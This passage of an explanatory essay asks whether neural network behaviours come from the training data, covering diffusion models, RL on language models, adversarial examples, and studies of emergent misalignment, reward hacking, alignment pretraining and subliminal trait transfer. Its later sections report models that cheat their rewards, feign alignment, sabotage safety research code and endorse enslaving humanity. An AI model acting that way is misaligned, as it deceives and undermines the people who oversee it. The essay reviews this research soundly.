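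In these cases, the data already contains the right answers, mixed with wrong ones, and choosing the most likely answer separates them. If everyone in the data made the same mistakes, the improvement would disappear. Zhang and colleagues say this averaging gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### New images from old patches

A diffusion model, a type of image generator, learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that a model that learned to do this perfectly would always end with an exact copy of a training image, so it would never produce a new one.

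At each step, the ideal model calculates how likely each training image is to be the one beneath the noise, then moves the picture towards an average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose there are two training images with a single pixel each, one with the value −1 and the other with the value 1. If the pixel is at 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second image has a probability of 92%, so the pixel moves up. At 0.6 the probability is 99%, which brings the weighted average closer to 1, so a small lead grows as it does in the cold magnet.

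Many image generators are convolutional, so they cannot reach the ideal. Each pixel in their output depends only on a neighbourhood of the input, and the same weights apply at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible noise removal under these two restrictions. Each neighbourhood moves towards its own best match in the training images, so different parts of the picture can come from different images and from different places within them.

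Suppose three training images have four patches each, and the model can choose each patch separately from any of the three. It can then make 3⁴ = 81 pictures, of which 78 are new. With 100 patches per image, it could make about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In practice the neighbourhoods overlap, so adjacent patches have to fit together, but a very large number of pictures usually remains possible.

The resulting formulas predict individual pictures without any training. Kamb and Ganguli applied them to the training images and the starting noise, then compared each result with the picture a trained network made from the same noise. They adjusted only the size of the neighbourhoods at each stage. For the best network on each of four image collections, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. For networks that also used attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, it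 was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw too many limbs. Late in the process, the neighbourhoods are too small for what is drawn in one part of the picture to depend on limbs elsewhere.

The novelty here comes from the architecture, because an ideal model trained on the same data would only make copies. The patches come from the data, so training on other photographs would lead to other pictures. The network would usually still be able to mix patches, but not if it were trained on identical blank images. Of the mechanisms considered so far, this one is closest to what de Jong and colleagues claim, because the general behaviour holds for very different data while the details depend on the data used.

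### Learning from play

Some networks generate their own training examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network guided a search through possible moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the result of the game and the moves the search selected, which improved later searches. AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time.

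Playing a game can reveal a pattern that isn't stated in its rules. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces a multiple of three will lose if the opponent plays well, because the opponent can always leave another multiple of three. A learner could discover this pattern by playing many games and recording who won.

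Finzi and colleagues illustrate their argument with AlphaZero, where the rules of the game and the algorithm are short but the trained network stores megabytes of information about good play. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best moves from the rules alone. The search makes some of that information available to everyone else.

AlphaZero trained without human games, and its new strategies therefore come from the search and from the rules that decide who has won. Different rules would lead to different strategies. In the counter game, for example, if taking the last counter lost instead of won, the losing positions would be 1, 4, 7 and so on.

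### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks them to determine the reward. Unlike AlphaZero, the model has already learned from a huge amount of human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more reliably.

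They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares an imaginary model before and after reinforcement learning. Before, each attempt has a 5% chance of success on every problem. Afterwards, each attempt has a 90% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

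| Attempts (k) | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models do far better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models solve more problems when given many. The paper reports this pattern across several families of models and training algorithms. It concludes that the original models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained models used, and that training made some others harder to reach.

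*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely token, solved only after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the original model solved 23.5% of the problems on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting. But when training continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even under more lenient scoring, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning.

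The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that the original model practically never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with four billion weights failed every puzzle in one family, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. The 100 test puzzles were separate from the 742 used in training, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

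The stages probably matter, because a pass-or-fail check gives little information about very hard problems. It gives at most 1 bit per attempt, about 0.08 bits on average if 1% of attempts succeed, and nothing if none do. Reinforcement learning needs some success to learn from, either on easier problems or on parts of the hard ones.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning makes a model better at steps it can already do, until the model can chain them into solutions that were previously out of reach. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, and has about a 0.01% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 36% of the time.

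Whether this counts as a new ability depends on what "already present" means. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so pass@k approaches 100% for any solvable problem as k grows. A model that chose at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts, but nobody would say it could prove the theorem. Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning adds nothing new therefore has to say how many attempts are reasonable. They also have to check the reasoning, because a model with many attempts may reach the right answer by luck.

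Published results don't settle the matter. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), about two thirds of the studies it covers on mathematics and programming mainly report better results on the first attempt, while about a third report that models solve more problems when allowed many attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that training on a stronger model's answers extends the range of problems a model can solve. That method adds new data, so new abilities are less surprising. The same survey warns that models may have seen test problems during earlier training, which would make an old ability look new or hide a real improvement.

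In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described what reinforcement learning adds to reasoning as debated. It tests competing explanations by intervening on a base model, one that hasn't had reinforcement learning, as the model works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the benefit to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If a few decisions account for most of the improvement, both sides are partly right, since the base model could already carry out most of the steps but would rarely have combined them into a solution.

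On either view, the original training data supply much of what the model needs, and the reward selects and strengthens it. Changing the reward could remove an ability without any change to the text, and a flawed reward can strengthen behaviour that nobody wanted. The effect of changing the text is harder to predict, because reinforcement learning might rebuild a missing step from simpler ones. To test this, researchers could filter examples of one step from the training text, repeat the same reinforcement learning and see whether the model still learns to solve problems that require that step.

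## Do harmful behaviours trace back to the training data?

A flawed reward can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. For several other kinds of misbehaviour, researchers have changed the data, the algorithm, the architecture or the starting weights to see whether the behaviour goes away. They have studied adversarial examples the longest. These are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong.

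The more recent cases involve chatbots, and papers about them often use the term "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want. "Emergent" here means that training on a narrow task unexpectedly changes the model's behaviour outside that task. It doesn't have the physicists' meaning of large-scale order.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes a person would hardly notice in an image can make a network misclassify it, for example by labelling a truck as a car. Researchers usually cap the size of the change. A cap of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

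Earlier explanations mostly treated these errors as flaws in the network or accidents of a limited training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced them to the data instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

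so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even after somebody alters every image in the most damaging way that the cap allows.

Suppose one feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label y in 90% of images, while another always equals 0.1y. The second predicts the class better. But suppose the cap lets someone shift either feature by 0.2. The first feature's average product with y only falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while the second's falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so the second now always indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, not robustness, so a network will readily use the second feature.

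To find out whether real photographs contain such brittle features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. The labels in this new training set look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

With randomly chosen new classes, the network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In another version, a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one, so every cat might be labelled "deer", for example. A network that relied on what people can see would then misclassify the cats in the test set. The network trained on these labels still classified 43.7% of all test images correctly, so the alterations must have carried information about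 the real classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle features from the data. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the algorithm trains on the most damaging altered version of each image. They rebuilt the training images to keep the features that this robust network used, then trained another network on them in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the images using a standard network's features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and reported the following accuracies on test images.

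| Training | Unaltered images | Altered, cap of 3/255 | Altered, cap of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The first three networks differ only in their training images, so the data caused the rise from 3.7% to 42.2%. With the larger cap, the benefit almost disappears, and adversarial training does far better. Adversarial training can count as a change of algorithm or of data, because the algorithm makes new training images during training.

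Crawford and colleagues also found that the rebuilt images still contained brittle features. They argue that a feature depends on how a network processes the image as well as on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) supports this view. Brittle features that helped networks with one training objective, such as predicting labels, were of little use to networks with a different kind of objective. Altered images that fooled one kind of network rarely fooled another.

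### Errors that belong to a single network

The networks trained on apparently wrong labels might have learned from faint traces of visible features in the altered images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy when the new classes were chosen at random. This explanation is less plausible when the new classes followed a fixed rule, because the visible features then point mainly to the wrong class.

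Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He found altered images that fool one network but not others trained for the same task. The table compares these images with ones made by the standard method.

| | Standard method | Nakkiran's images |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the network they were made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
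| Normal test accuracy of a network trained on them | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The newly trained network had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Changing the random seed therefore removes nearly all of these particular errors, though a new network makes errors of its own. Another network can also learn almost nothing about the real classes from these images. Networks trained on them learned the wrong labels, as a person would.

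Nakkiran also made a data set that he says has no brittle features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A standard image network fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, but a change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer for almost every test image.

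The same network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile later as it memorised the wrong labels. It became fragile only when the data had both wrong labels and pixel noise, so either cleaner data or a shorter training run would have prevented the problem here, even though the data contained no brittle features.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed brittle features were the only cause. They argued that these features are enough to keep networks vulnerable even if developers fix every other flaw. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images don't transfer to other networks, which fits their view that transfer happens when networks share brittle features.

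Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two causes are by checking whether images altered to fool one network also changed the answers of four others with different seeds. With a cap of 3/255 on the alterations, about 40% of the successful ones left the other networks' answers almost unchanged, which suggests errors specific to one network. With a cap of 8/255, only 0.2% did. Standard methods evidently exploit features of the data when the cap is high enough to let them change those features.

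The same paper tested a training algorithm called sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. With a cap of 3/255, it reduced the share of network-specific errors from about 40% to 16%, but it did not increase the size of the change needed to alter the brittle features. The algorithm therefore reduces one source of adversarial examples and leaves the other almost unchanged.

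### Packing many features into few neurons

More recently, researchers have looked for an explanation inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons, which researchers call superposition. The patterns overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates or suppresses others. This usually does little harm because only a few features are active in any ordinary image.

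A network with four classes and two neurons shows how the overlap can cause errors. The inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ measure the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. Suppose the first neuron computes x₁ − x₃ and the second x₂ − x₄. The scores for the four classes are these two numbers and their negatives:

x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁, x₄ − x₂

For the input (0.50, 0.45, 0, 0), the scores are 0.50, 0.45, −0.50 and −0.45, and the network correctly picks the first class. If x₃ rises to 0.10, the first score falls to 0.40 and the network wrongly picks the second class. Only the evidence for the third class has changed, and the first class still has the most evidence. With four neurons, each score could equal its own input, and this error could not occur.

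In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks of this kind. Because the right answer is a simple calculation, they could check that an alteration had not changed it. When the network had fewer neurons than classes, the alterations that caused errors closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When it had one neuron per class, they found no alteration that caused an error in 1,000 attempts.

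In these experiments, the shortage of neurons made the networks vulnerable, and the data determined whether they shared the same weaknesses. When the inputs were independent, networks with different seeds arranged their features differently, and alterations that fooled one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When neighbouring inputs tended to be active together, they all arranged them in nearly the same way, and the rate rose to 98%.

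Stevinson and colleagues also put a narrow layer into vision transformers that sort photographs into ten classes. With two neurons in that layer, predictions from the last layer's weights correlated at 0.89 with an alteration's actual effects on the other classes. With ten neurons, the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay produced a similar pattern without a narrow layer, because the network then used fewer directions than it had available. These correlations show that alterations can exploit overlapping features in realistic networks, but not that wider networks are safe. Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but that they haven't shown it to be necessary.

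In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger suggestion that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Vulnerability fell for a while when the features settled into opposite pairs, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

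In a larger image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a network like this. They measured superposition indirectly, using a second network trained to break the image network's activity down into separate features. The second network made smaller errors when the image network was more robust. This agrees with their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

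The brittle-feature and superposition explanations are compatible. For example, a feature could be brittle because its pattern overlaps with many others. The data influence both which features are useful and how a network arranges them.

### Networks that have seen no data

The strongest case for independence from the data comes from networks that have never been trained. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, extending earlier proofs for fully connected networks. The proof relies on a property of spaces with many dimensions. If a random network answers "yes" for about half of all inputs of a given length, nearly every input is close to one with the opposite answer.

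One version covers activation functions such as tanh, for which reversing the input's sign reverses the output's. For a fully connected network with d inputs and almost any input x, the probability that the network's answer changes somewhere within a distance of

τ/√(d − 2) × length of x

is at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), for any choice of τ. With a million inputs and τ = 12, a change of about 1.2% of the input's length is enough with a probability of about 98%.

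In a convolutional network, d is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a network that processes photographs pixel by pixel. The theorem also does not directly cover trained networks. But it shows that adversarial examples can exist without any training data, so learned features cannot explain all of them.

As with the unstored states in Hopfield's memory, the answer depends on how generally we describe the behaviour. Almost any random network of the kinds covered by the proof can be fooled by some slightly altered input. But the training data strongly influences which alterations make a trained network classify trucks as cars, and whether those alterations also fool other networks.

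### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Chatbot developers often fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task could make a chatbot misbehave in general, and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely did this, while the fine-tuned model did it more than 80% of the time, according to a summary by Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher.

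The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. At other times it gave harmful or violent advice. Because the questions were selected, the 20% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the broad effects appeared only in some cases.

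*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls that Betley and colleagues ran. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so extra training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the request gave a legitimate educational reason for the flaws. The model's broader behaviour therefore depended on the context in which it learned to write flawed code, and not just on the code.

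The fine-tuning data contain no call to enslave humanity, and few people reading them would have predicted that the model would make one. But the behaviour depends on those data, because it disappeared in the controls. The controls don't show where the model learned the broader behaviour that the insecure code brought out.

One explanation is that the model learned character traits in pretraining. The pretraining text contains many villains, cheats and cynics, and predicting what they say next requires some representation of their character. Training a chatbot to deliver insecure code without warning might then strengthen a general tendency to act like such a character. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a feature in GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the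 pretraining text. Strengthening this feature made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour.

This shows that the feature helps control the behaviour, but doesn't identify the documents that created it. To identify them, an experimenter would have to change the pretraining text, train a new model on it and repeat the fine-tuning on insecure code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a chatbot's safety training, which had suppressed harmful behaviour that was already there. In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, which counts against the simple version in which any further training causes erosion. Insecure code could still erode safety training more than secure code does. Testing a model that never had safety training could help to separate the explanations, because it would have none to erode, but fine-tuning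 could still strengthen a character trait.

In both explanations, the behaviour comes from earlier training, and both could be partly right. Nature Asia reports that it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

### When the reward allows cheating

In the insecure-code experiments, people chose the bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a case in which the model produced its own bad examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a broken program appear to pass its tests.

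Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users in tests, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

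The reward directly favoured only the cheating. When the researchers prevented the cheating, the broader misbehaviour didn't develop, so the loophole in the reward was necessary for it under those conditions. Standard safety training on chat conversations reduced misbehaviour in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks that involved taking actions. More varied safety training worked better.

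The most informative change was telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. As in the educational control for insecure code, the narrow behaviour stayed roughly the same while its meaning changed, and the meaning determined how widely the misbehaviour spread.

A model probably couldn't react to this difference unless its earlier training had taught it how permission relates to cheating. The pretraining text therefore plausibly contributes to the effect, even though the researchers removed the effect by changing the reward or the instructions. Because the model was given additional information about cheating, the experiment also doesn't show how often a model would find the same loopholes unaided.

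### Changing what a model reads about AI

Pretraining text contains a lot of discussion of AI, including stories and warnings about systems that turn against people. A model that learns to predict this text might behave as the text says AI systems do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of such discussion.

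Researchers increased the share of artificial documents in the training data about misaligned AI in one condition and about well-behaved AI in another. The documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while those about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but did not disappear after post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

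This is direct evidence that pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves, because the researchers changed the text and trained again. Fine-tuning an existing chatbot can't provide such evidence, since its pretraining has already happened. The result also makes the character-trait explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a score after pretraining and a change after fine-tuning on insecure code could have different causes.

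Documents about misaligned AI can make a model behave worse without being necessary for misbehaviour. A model trained on no text about AI could still learn about deception and revenge from novels and news reports. A drop from 45% to 9% after adding good examples is consistent with this, because the good examples may outweigh the bad ones without replacing them.

As with filtering, a good control uses the same amount of text. For example, adding the same number of documents in the same style, but about reliable bridges, would help to show whether the descriptions of AI behaviour cause the effect.

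### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In the cases above, someone reading the training data could at least find material connected with the misbehaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model with a trait, such as an obsession with cats, produces something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. Researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on that output.

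There are no references to cats in the numbers, but the student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference for them and may name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues found it in one of Google's Gemma models. Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

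The effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same model. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 1. Its answer to a number question is u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Someone creates the teacher by raising u to 1.2, so its answer to the number question becomes 2.2.

A student that starts with both weights at 1 answers 2. Gradient descent towards the teacher's answer of 2.2 raises both weights to 1.1, so the student's fondness for cats rises from 1 to 1.1, although it has trained only on numbers. Another student, trained on the same data, starts with u = 0.5 and v = 1.9 and answers 2.4. To reach 2.2, gradient descent lowers both weights by 0.1, so this student's fondness for cats falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

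Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single small training step. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount δ, its output on some input differs by about ∇f · δ, where ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. With half the squared difference between the outputs as the loss and a learning rate of η, the student's weights change by

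Δw = η (∇f · δ) ∇f

To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, we multiply this change by δ:

Δw · δ = η (∇f · δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher to first order, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has different slopes, and the product can have either sign. The proof establishes the direction in which the student moves but not how far, so we can't use it to predict whether a real chatbot will acquire a noticeable trait.

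This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The teacher's answer of 2.2 instead of 2 carries information about its weights, even though a person would see only a number. The trait therefore reaches the student through the data, and removing every document that mentions cats would not stop it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* challenges the usual account by attributing the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. If this is right, the effect requires LoRA as well as shared starting weights. Researchers can't easily check this for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

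LoRA can't explain every example, though. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small network, without LoRA, to copy a digit classifier's responses to images of pure noise, using only outputs that had no connection with the ten digits. The network still learned to recognise more than half of the digits in a standard test, provided it had the same starting weights as the classifier. But the effect in language models could depend on LoRA, since these models are much larger and the traits are less closely tied to a single task.

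### Which change removed the behaviour?

The table sorts the cases by the ingredient that researchers changed in their counterfactual tests.

| Ingredient changed | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Rebuild the images from a robust network's features | Fewer adversarial errors with a small cap, hardly any benefit with a larger one |
| Fine-tuning data | Give an educational reason for the insecure code | No broad misbehaviour |
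| Pretraining text | Add documents about well-behaved AI | Misalignment score down from 45% to 9% |
| Reward | Prevent cheating on programming tasks | No broader misbehaviour |
| Instructions during training | Say that cheating is acceptable | Cheating continues, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappears |
| Algorithm | Use adversarial training | Far fewer adversarial errors |
| Architecture | Provide one neuron per class in a small network | No adversarial examples found |
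| Random seed | Train the same network again | Errors specific to the first network disappear |
| Starting model | Use a student unrelated to the teacher | Traits generally no longer pass through unrelated data |

Adversarial examples appear under four ingredients because several ingredients can be necessary for the same result, as in the network with two weights. The pretraining text probably matters in more of the chatbot cases than the table shows, since only Tice and colleagues changed it. Anyone who starts with an existing chatbot can test the effect of fine-tuning, rewards or instructions, but can't change its pretraining text.

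## What does the answer change in assessing the risks of AI?

The source of a behaviour matters in practice because developers can filter training text, change a reward or redesign a network, but each of these only affects behaviour that depends on what they change. More broadly, De Jong and colleagues write that emergent behaviour "may lead to unpredictable capabilities", and they leave open whether emergent structures give more complex networks entirely new abilities. They are more cautious about their own channels, which they describe as "not necessarily involved in the function of the neural network".

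De Jong and colleagues refer to "security risks" without defining them, and cite three works: a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, a 2018 analysis for the European Parliament called *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues cover security, AI safety and misuse in separate chapters, so de Jong and colleagues probably mean "security" in a broad sense.

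AI risk here covers accidents, misuse and attacks. In an accident, a system does harm that nobody intended. In misuse, somebody uses a working system to do harm, for example to write malicious software. In an attack, somebody interferes with the system itself, perhaps by altering its inputs or planting examples in its training data. An unexpected ability mostly adds to the risk of misuse, while an unexpected flaw makes accidents and attacks more likely.

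### From emergence to risk

The argument that emergence creates risk predates the work on channels. Bommasani and colleagues call behaviour emergent if it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", which covers almost everything a network learns from examples. They argue that such emergence leaves people uncertain about what a model can do and how it might fail.

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) preferred to define emergence as a qualitative change that results from a change in quantity. He expected some new abilities to appear quite suddenly. An ability to hack computers might then enable misuse before anyone could respond, and deception might appear as models got better at planning. He estimated that new abilities took six months to five years to become widespread, whereas institutions often take years or decades to respond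 to a new technology.

Neither argument requires a behaviour to be independent of the training data. A hacking ability that a model learned entirely from its training text could still appear suddenly and leave little time to respond. The argument that does require independence has four premises:

1. Training creates structure in a network that the data do not determine.
2. This structure affects how the network behaves.
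3. Nobody can foresee the resulting behaviour from the data.
4. Some of the resulting behaviour is dangerous.

If all four are true, developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour by checking the training data alone.

Training creates some structure whatever the data. The balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights follows from a theorem that holds for any data set, and the limit on sharpness depends on the learning rate. The main objection is that the data still determine a great deal within these limits. The claim that channels are independent of the data is also much less certain than either of these results.

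It is harder to show that such structure affects behaviour. The best evidence that it does is the bias towards simple functions, since weakening this bias made networks worse on new inputs even with the same training examples. But that bias exists before training. Structure in the weights can also have no effect on behaviour. For example, rescaling the weights of some ReLU neurons, as in the proof of the balance rule, would spoil the match between incoming and outgoing weights that de Jong and colleagues measured, without changing the network's behaviour.

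Nobody can foresee the behaviour from the data alone, but developers may still be able to foresee it because they know more than the data. For example, anyone who knows that a network has no biases can tell in advance that it will predict a price of zero for a house whose inputs are all zero.

Adversarial examples are the best evidence that some of this behaviour is dangerous. Attackers can exploit them, and Daniely proved that they can exist without any training data. But the proof concerns untrained networks, and adversarial examples are a vulnerability, not one of the capabilities that de Jong and colleagues write about. None of the experiments described so far shows that a network would acquire a dangerous ability, such as writing malicious software, regardless of its data and reward. Some behaviour is independent of the data and some is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that any dangerous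 ability is independent of the data.

Developers need to check more than the training data, even if all dangerous behaviour depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code or with a flawed reward misbehaved in ways that few people would have predicted from the data. Whether a behaviour depends on the data matters more for deciding which checks and remedies can work.

### Is independent behaviour harder to foresee?

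*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the systemic risks from foundation models have no easily identifiable bounds because the models have emergent capabilities. This assumes that emergence implies unpredictability, which it doesn't in physics. Whether emergent behaviour can be predicted depends on what we mean by prediction.

McKenzie distinguishes three meanings of prediction. Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole from the parts and their interactions alone. Historical prediction means that somebody predicted the property before anyone observed it. Dynamical prediction means following a system's course over time, which is difficult in chaotic systems because a tiny change at the start can lead to a very different result.

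A property can be predictable in one of these senses and unpredictable in another. Nobody can predict which way the cold magnet will end up pointing, or which neurons will form a channel, without knowing the exact starting state. But theorists can calculate the size of the final magnetisation and state conditions under which they expect a channel to form. This more general kind of prediction is usually more useful for assessing risk, because a developer who wants to know whether a model will deceive people doesn't need to know which neurons will be involved.

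Behaviour that doesn't depend on the training data can even be easier to predict. McKenzie discusses universality, which partly means that many details of a system don't affect whether it has an emergent property. For example, adding non-magnetic impurities to a superconducting element doesn't stop it from being a superconductor. If some behaviour of a network doesn't depend on its data, outside researchers can study it with public data, even when a company keeps its training text secret.

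Suppose researchers train networks on 30 randomly chosen data sets and see the same behaviour every time. If one data set in ten failed to produce it, the chance of this result would be only about 4%, so they can be fairly confident that at least 90% of similar data sets would produce it. But when a behaviour depends on a few documents among billions, researchers may learn nothing about it from experiments on other data.

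This only works if the behaviour also stays the same in much larger networks, which thirty small ones can't show. Different mechanisms can also produce the same large-scale result, as McKenzie points out. For example, researchers can reproduce water's phase diagram, sometimes in impressive detail, by treating its molecules as rigid bodies with point charges, which real molecules are not. A theory might likewise predict channels correctly in small networks for the wrong reason, then fail when the architecture or learning algorithm changes.

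McKenzie also describes informational closure, meaning an observer can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without more information about its parts. The mean-field magnet has this property when infinitely large, because its present magnetisation and temperature determine what happens next. The equation for nodal connectivity doesn't have it, because its growth rates depend on details that the connectivities don't include.

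If a dangerous behaviour followed from the learning algorithm, developers might be able to predict it exactly and still be unable to prevent it by changing the data. They would have to change the algorithm, the architecture or the starting weights, which for a large model could mean repeating an expensive training run.

### Weaknesses that many models share

If a weakness does not depend on the data, every network of the same kind might have it. Bommasani and colleagues warned about shared weaknesses in 2021, when developers adapted almost all of the best language systems from a few models such as BERT. They call this homogenization, and they warn that any flaw in the original model passes to all the adapted ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that if a few similar models power many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), those agents may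 fail in the same way or have the same security weaknesses.

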